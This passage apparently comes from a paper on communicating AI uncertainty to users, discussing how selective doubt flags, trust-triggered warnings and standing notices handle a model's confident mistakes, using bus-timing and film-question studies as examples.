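Selective uncertainty fails most seriously when a model is wrong but its estimate of p is high. In the bus example, a model that was 88% confident but right 79% of the time (the average for the models Michael and colleagues tested) would express no doubt, although its accuracy is just below the 80% limit. When a model invents a detail in answering the film questions, it may have no sign that anything is missing.

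The absence of stated uncertainty could then make things worse, as a missing alert can. The better the model usually is at flagging doubtful answers, the less reason users have to check the answers it doesn't flag, including its confident mistakes.

A warning triggered by the user's trust doesn't fully solve this. CRiDiT could respond to inserted faults because a person had labelled them. If its machine score had come from the model's own confidence, an undetected mistake would have left that score high and the gap small. Trust-triggered explanations have a similar weakness, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time produces no opposing argument to show.

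A standing notice doesn't depend on the model detecting its own mistakes. It applies to every answer, so it covers confident mistakes but doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Designers could make it more specific by naming the kinds of question on which independent tests have found the model unreliable, such as those about small visual details in films. That would have given Marcoccia and colleagues' participants a reason to doubt the advice even when the model expressed no doubt.
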